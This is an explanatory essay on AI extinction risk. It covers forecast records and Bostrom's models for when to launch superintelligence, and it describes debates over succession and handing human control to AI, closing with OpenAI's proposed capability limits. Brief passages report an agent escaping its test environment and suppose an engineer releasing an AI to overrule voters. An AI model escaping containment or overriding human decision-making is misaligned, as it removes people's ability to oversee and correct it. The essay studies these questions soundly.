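Some experts have signed warnings that give no probability. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that the world should give the danger of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini object that this made a divided field sound unanimous. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could honestly have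 signed the statement.

A statement of October 2025, which Hinton and Bengio also signed, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In November 2026, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Statements like theirs deserve some weight because they come from people with a commercial interest in building advanced AI. But they are easy to make, and critics such as Andreessen suspect some AI executives of wanting regulation that would protect them from competitors.

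### How good have the forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction, but many of the same kinds of people have also predicted the pace of AI, and those predictions are becoming possible to check. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked eighteen months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on a difficult mathematics test by the end of the year, which was bolder than most forecasts, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

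Other forecasts also suggest that experts underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in the summer of 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30 per cent or less. AI solved one in September 2026. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected AI to reliably complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

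The superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction therefore deserve less weight than their general record would suggest. LEAP's experts think a catastrophe is about five times as likely if progress is rapid, so anyone who underestimates the pace will probably underestimate the danger too. But this argument is limited, because a forecaster can be right about test scores and company revenue and still know nothing about what goals a superintelligence would have.

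Over a longer record, forecasters who extended curves that fitted past data well have erred in both directions. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining in the early 1900s, predicted that the progress of thought would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later, Theodore Modis, a leading critic of curves like Adams's, modelled the spread of the internet and predicted that use would level off at about 72 per cent of Americans. The figure has since passed 90 per cent.

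### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. Forecasters have no past cases or accepted theory to work from, so they have only their personal judgement. That judgement is useful when they have a track record on similar questions, which no one has for extinction from AI.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will hardly show whether the superforecasters of 2022 or the specialists were right. The superforecasters put the chance of survival at 99.6 per cent and the specialists put it at 97 per cent, so survival would fit the first estimate only about 1.03 times as well as the second. A forecaster who had greatly exaggerated a small risk would also never have to admit the mistake.

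Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, since individual researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. But she gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, the surveys disproved an earlier, reassuring claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction. Second, policy can't avoid guesses about the future. A government that lets companies build superintelligence as fast as they can is implicitly betting that the risk is small.

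Her reply refutes the argument that the lack of a reliable probability is a reason to assume the risk is zero, but it does not make the survey estimates reliable. A policy that makes sense at a risk of 20 per cent but not at 1 per cent needs better evidence than a survey in which a change of wording doubled the median.

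## Weighing the danger against the benefits: decision models and disputes about value

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on what people could gain from it. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring only cheaper software should refuse even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, while someone who expects it to cure ageing might accept a much higher one. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how large a risk such benefits would justify. Their answers depend heavily on whose lives they count, and most don't consider whether people would mind losing control.

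### What people could gain

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known account of a good outcome. He hopes that AI will defeat most diseases, cure most mental illness and help poor countries grow rapidly. In what he calls a dream scenario, their economies grow by 20 per cent a year, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in roughly a decade. A well-aligned superintelligence might also make other catastrophes less likely, for instance by helping governments avoid wars and counter engineered diseases.

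Amodei doubts that life would become meaningless if machines did all the work, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which people also lose the practical reasons for much of what they do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a robot might be better than any parent at bringing up children. Bostrom argues that life could still be good, because people would have pleasure, beauty and activities they enjoyed for their own sake, and could set themselves goals, as players do in a game. Some things, such as keeping a promise to a friend, would also count only if a person did them.

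In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that most readers will respond to these scenarios with "yuck". But chess players have shown that people can enjoy an activity long after machines surpass them at it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) he argues that people alive today might do well to accept a very high risk. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody does; about 170,000 people die every day.

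His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

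(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good life is before and after. If life became twice as good in addition to being 20 years longer, the limit would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

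Most of the survey estimates of extinction risk are far below all these limits. But the comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it, and people could also wait while researchers made AI safer.

### How long to wait

Waiting lets the risk fall, but some people die before the launch and miss its benefits. Bostrom's formula for the delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

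t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the answer is negative, the best time to launch is now. The same formula can be put more simply: wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), then launch. With his figures for life expectancy, it gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
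|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

A fall of 10 per cent a year here means that a risk of 50 per cent drops to 45 per cent, then to 40.5. When safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

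The 19 per cent threshold is probably too high even on Bostrom's own terms. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the population. The real rate is lower because most people alive today will die decades from now. At that rate, a short delay would be worthwhile whenever the risk from superintelligence was above about 6 per cent. The advantage of waiting would shrink as the population aged.

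Bostrom tests other changes to the model. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and allowing for that caution makes the best delay before launch longer. Caring less about the distant future also makes it longer, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes it shorter, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

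He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Progress might be very rapid for the first weeks or months and fast for the next year or so, then slow as the easier problems run out. A pause at that stage would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause now. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing for perhaps a few months or years before using it fully. If tests kept finding problems, the pause should last longer.

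He warns that a badly managed pause could do harm. Research might move to secret or military programmes, enforcement might require oppressive surveillance, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer pause and use some of its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. It can therefore last no longer than the lead, which he estimates is a few months at present.

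### Whose lives count

The results depend above all on counting only people who are already alive, and not those who would otherwise have been born later. For people already alive, extinction means losing an average of 40 years each, which is little compared with 1,400.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had counted those people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that because the universe could support enormous numbers of people for billions of years, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument holds even if people never settle other galaxies. If humanity lasted another million years with about 130 million births a year, cutting extinction risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save an expected 13 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

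Long delays are also dangerous, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs this danger against the risk from AI. Suppose other causes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping people out each year, and launching AI today has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If safety work reduces the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting 38 years gives humanity the best chance of survival, while waiting 9 years is best for people alive today. If it reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait for humanity is 170 years, but people who counted only themselves would launch at once.

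Charles Jones examined a different trade-off, between wealth and the risk of extinction, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth. The AI is worth running until people are so rich that a 10 per cent rise in income no longer makes up for a 1 per cent risk of death.

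The best time to stop running the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income brings the same gain in wellbeing, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but has a one-in-three chance of killing them all. If each doubling brings only half the gain of the one before, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run about a 4 per cent risk of extinction. As Bostrom notes, the acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Rich people may care little about more money but still want to live longer.

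### Objections to the surgery

Häggström finds it reckless to publish the calculation for existing people first and leave everyone else for later work. Bostrom says that he has set future generations aside and that his analysis does not support any particular policy, but Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom disown a conclusion that politicians and AI companies may take literally. Bostrom treats considering only existing people as one part of a more complicated ethical view, worth working out separately because many people care most about themselves and those around them.

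People also care about things that life expectancy leaves out. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives and finds that the effects roughly cancel, because grandparents might want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, who might want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. His calculation still omits the wish some people have for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no poll to support this, but people's reluctance to toss a coin for a doubled lifespan suggests he may be right.

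Häggström's other objection is that a surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, whereas whoever launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including people who had not agreed. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has a practical way of obtaining that, but it would still be odd to defend the launch as being in people's interests without trying to find out whether they wanted it.

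Averages can also hide how a benefit is distributed. Bostrom says that the risk in his model can stand for the share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would call that mass murder. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as 1,400 years under a cruel dictator.

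Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would still be alive at the end. Research on ageing could therefore greatly reduce the number of people who die while superintelligence is delayed, but nobody knows how soon it will succeed.

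### Would losing control be bad in itself?

Bostrom's calculation counts losing control as a harm only if people die, so it includes no loss for the rich citizens whose votes and strikes no longer matter. He notes that the acceptable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence may be higher than 97 per cent, and plausibly 100 per cent, because such an AI might leave many people alive.

Some people would welcome machines as humanity's successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would carry on our civilisation after surpassing us. Parents usually hope that their children will outdo them, and he thought people could feel the same about machines.

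Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, gives a more political argument. He said in a 2025 interview that no single authority speaks for humanity, so nobody can stop researchers from discovering how intelligence works. He argued that they will go beyond human-level intelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". It also reports that Google co-founder Larry Page has called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist".

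Sutton's four steps are a prediction, and a prediction can't show that an outcome is good. Everyone's death is also inevitable at present, but few people think doctors should therefore stop delaying it. People who welcome succession have to believe the successors would make the world better. Moravec's comparison with children suggests that this belief depends on shared values. Parents are glad to be surpassed by children who share much of what they value, but a misaligned AI might value nothing that people do.

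In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) attacks two arguments for this view. He writes that some supporters of faster AI development treat natural selection as a moral guide and conclude that the fittest minds should inherit the Earth. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI, so he partly agrees with their forecast, but he is appalled that they welcome it.

Hendrycks is more worried about utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, regardless of whose it is. If digital minds could be happier than people and need fewer resources, a strict utilitarian would want to fill the universe with them. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have proposed a compromise that would give digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and people the rest, which could still make every person extremely rich. Hendrycks objects that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. If voters decided to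 keep humans in charge for good, an engineer who thought this would prevent trillions of happy digital lives from existing might release an AI able to overrule the voters, and accept some risk of human extinction.

Hendrycks names leading figures at Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. He says members also lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names favours extinction, and he gives no example of anyone acting as his engineer does. He also cites Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because it would be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's impressions, not survey results. The AI researcher David Krueger has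 also told Canadian parliamentarians that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, is to care about others in proportion to how closely connected we are to them. On this view, a parent may put her own child first, and humanity need not give way to happier strangers. Critics in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* reply that it also gives a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. One of them adds that even people who want flourishing digital successors must solve alignment first, because a misaligned AI would not pursue anyone's wellbeing, including its own. On this point, utilitarians who count digital minds have as much reason for caution as Hendrycks does.

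Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, rejects rule by AI, even if the AI is kind. Torres is responding to *AI 2040*, a plan by the *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which people willingly hand power to trustworthy superintelligent systems. Torres argues that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want this, and that there is little reason to think they would change their minds if they understood it better. Torres also argues that the planners have neglected the transition, which could itself provoke a war. Torres cites no poll for the claim about public opinion, but the argument about war doesn't depend on one, since a determined minority could resist a handover that most people accepted.

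The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Torres quotes, thinks a permanent ban on AI smarter than people would be the greater loss, leaving humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But people who could never overrule their AI guardians, however well treated, would also resemble children who never grew up. Anyone who values self-government would care most about whether people could take their power back, as a patient who lets a doctor decide can still change doctors.

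### The dispute of November 2026

Many people in AI companies expect this loss of control without wanting it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI laboratory who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this attitude the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people share it because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it.

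The argument became a public dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, much as advocates of self-driving cars do, that if AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. Amodei had said in February that "life-critical" decisions were ones "we really want to turn over" to AI, and in 2024 he had suggested an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

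Rival executives had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He would not hand over governing, but he said that giving AI more freedom in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. The Straits Times'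 *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since hospital staff who let AI choose drug doses have not given up free will. The remark about distributing resources fits much less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The distinction may also be hard to maintain. A city might let AI dispatch its ambulances, then plan its hospitals, then draft its health budget, and each step could save lives. If the council eventually approved every budget because no member understood it, AI would be governing the city's health service even though nobody had voted for that. Kulveit and colleagues warn of this kind of drift, and none of the executives explains in these statements how to prevent it.

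### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI proposed an answer on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, who signed it, argue that the wish to empower people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This concern goes further than the usual worry about misalignment, and it contradicts the plan in *AI 2040*, which treats trustworthy AI as reason enough to hand over power.

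They want all the leading developers to accept limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do, and measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that could narrow the next word only to the equivalent of ten equally likely choices would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower.

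Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, is easy to measure and hard to confuse with a model's conversational style. But language models overtook people at this task years ago, so the score doesn't show how far AI exceeds people at anything people care about. Two models with the same score can also differ greatly in ability, because developers improve models after their main training and give them better tools.

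The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did pause work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. Its leaders say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, which is also why they want rivals to accept the same rules. A company can stop for a few days by itself, but a limit lasting years would need competitors and governments to enforce it.
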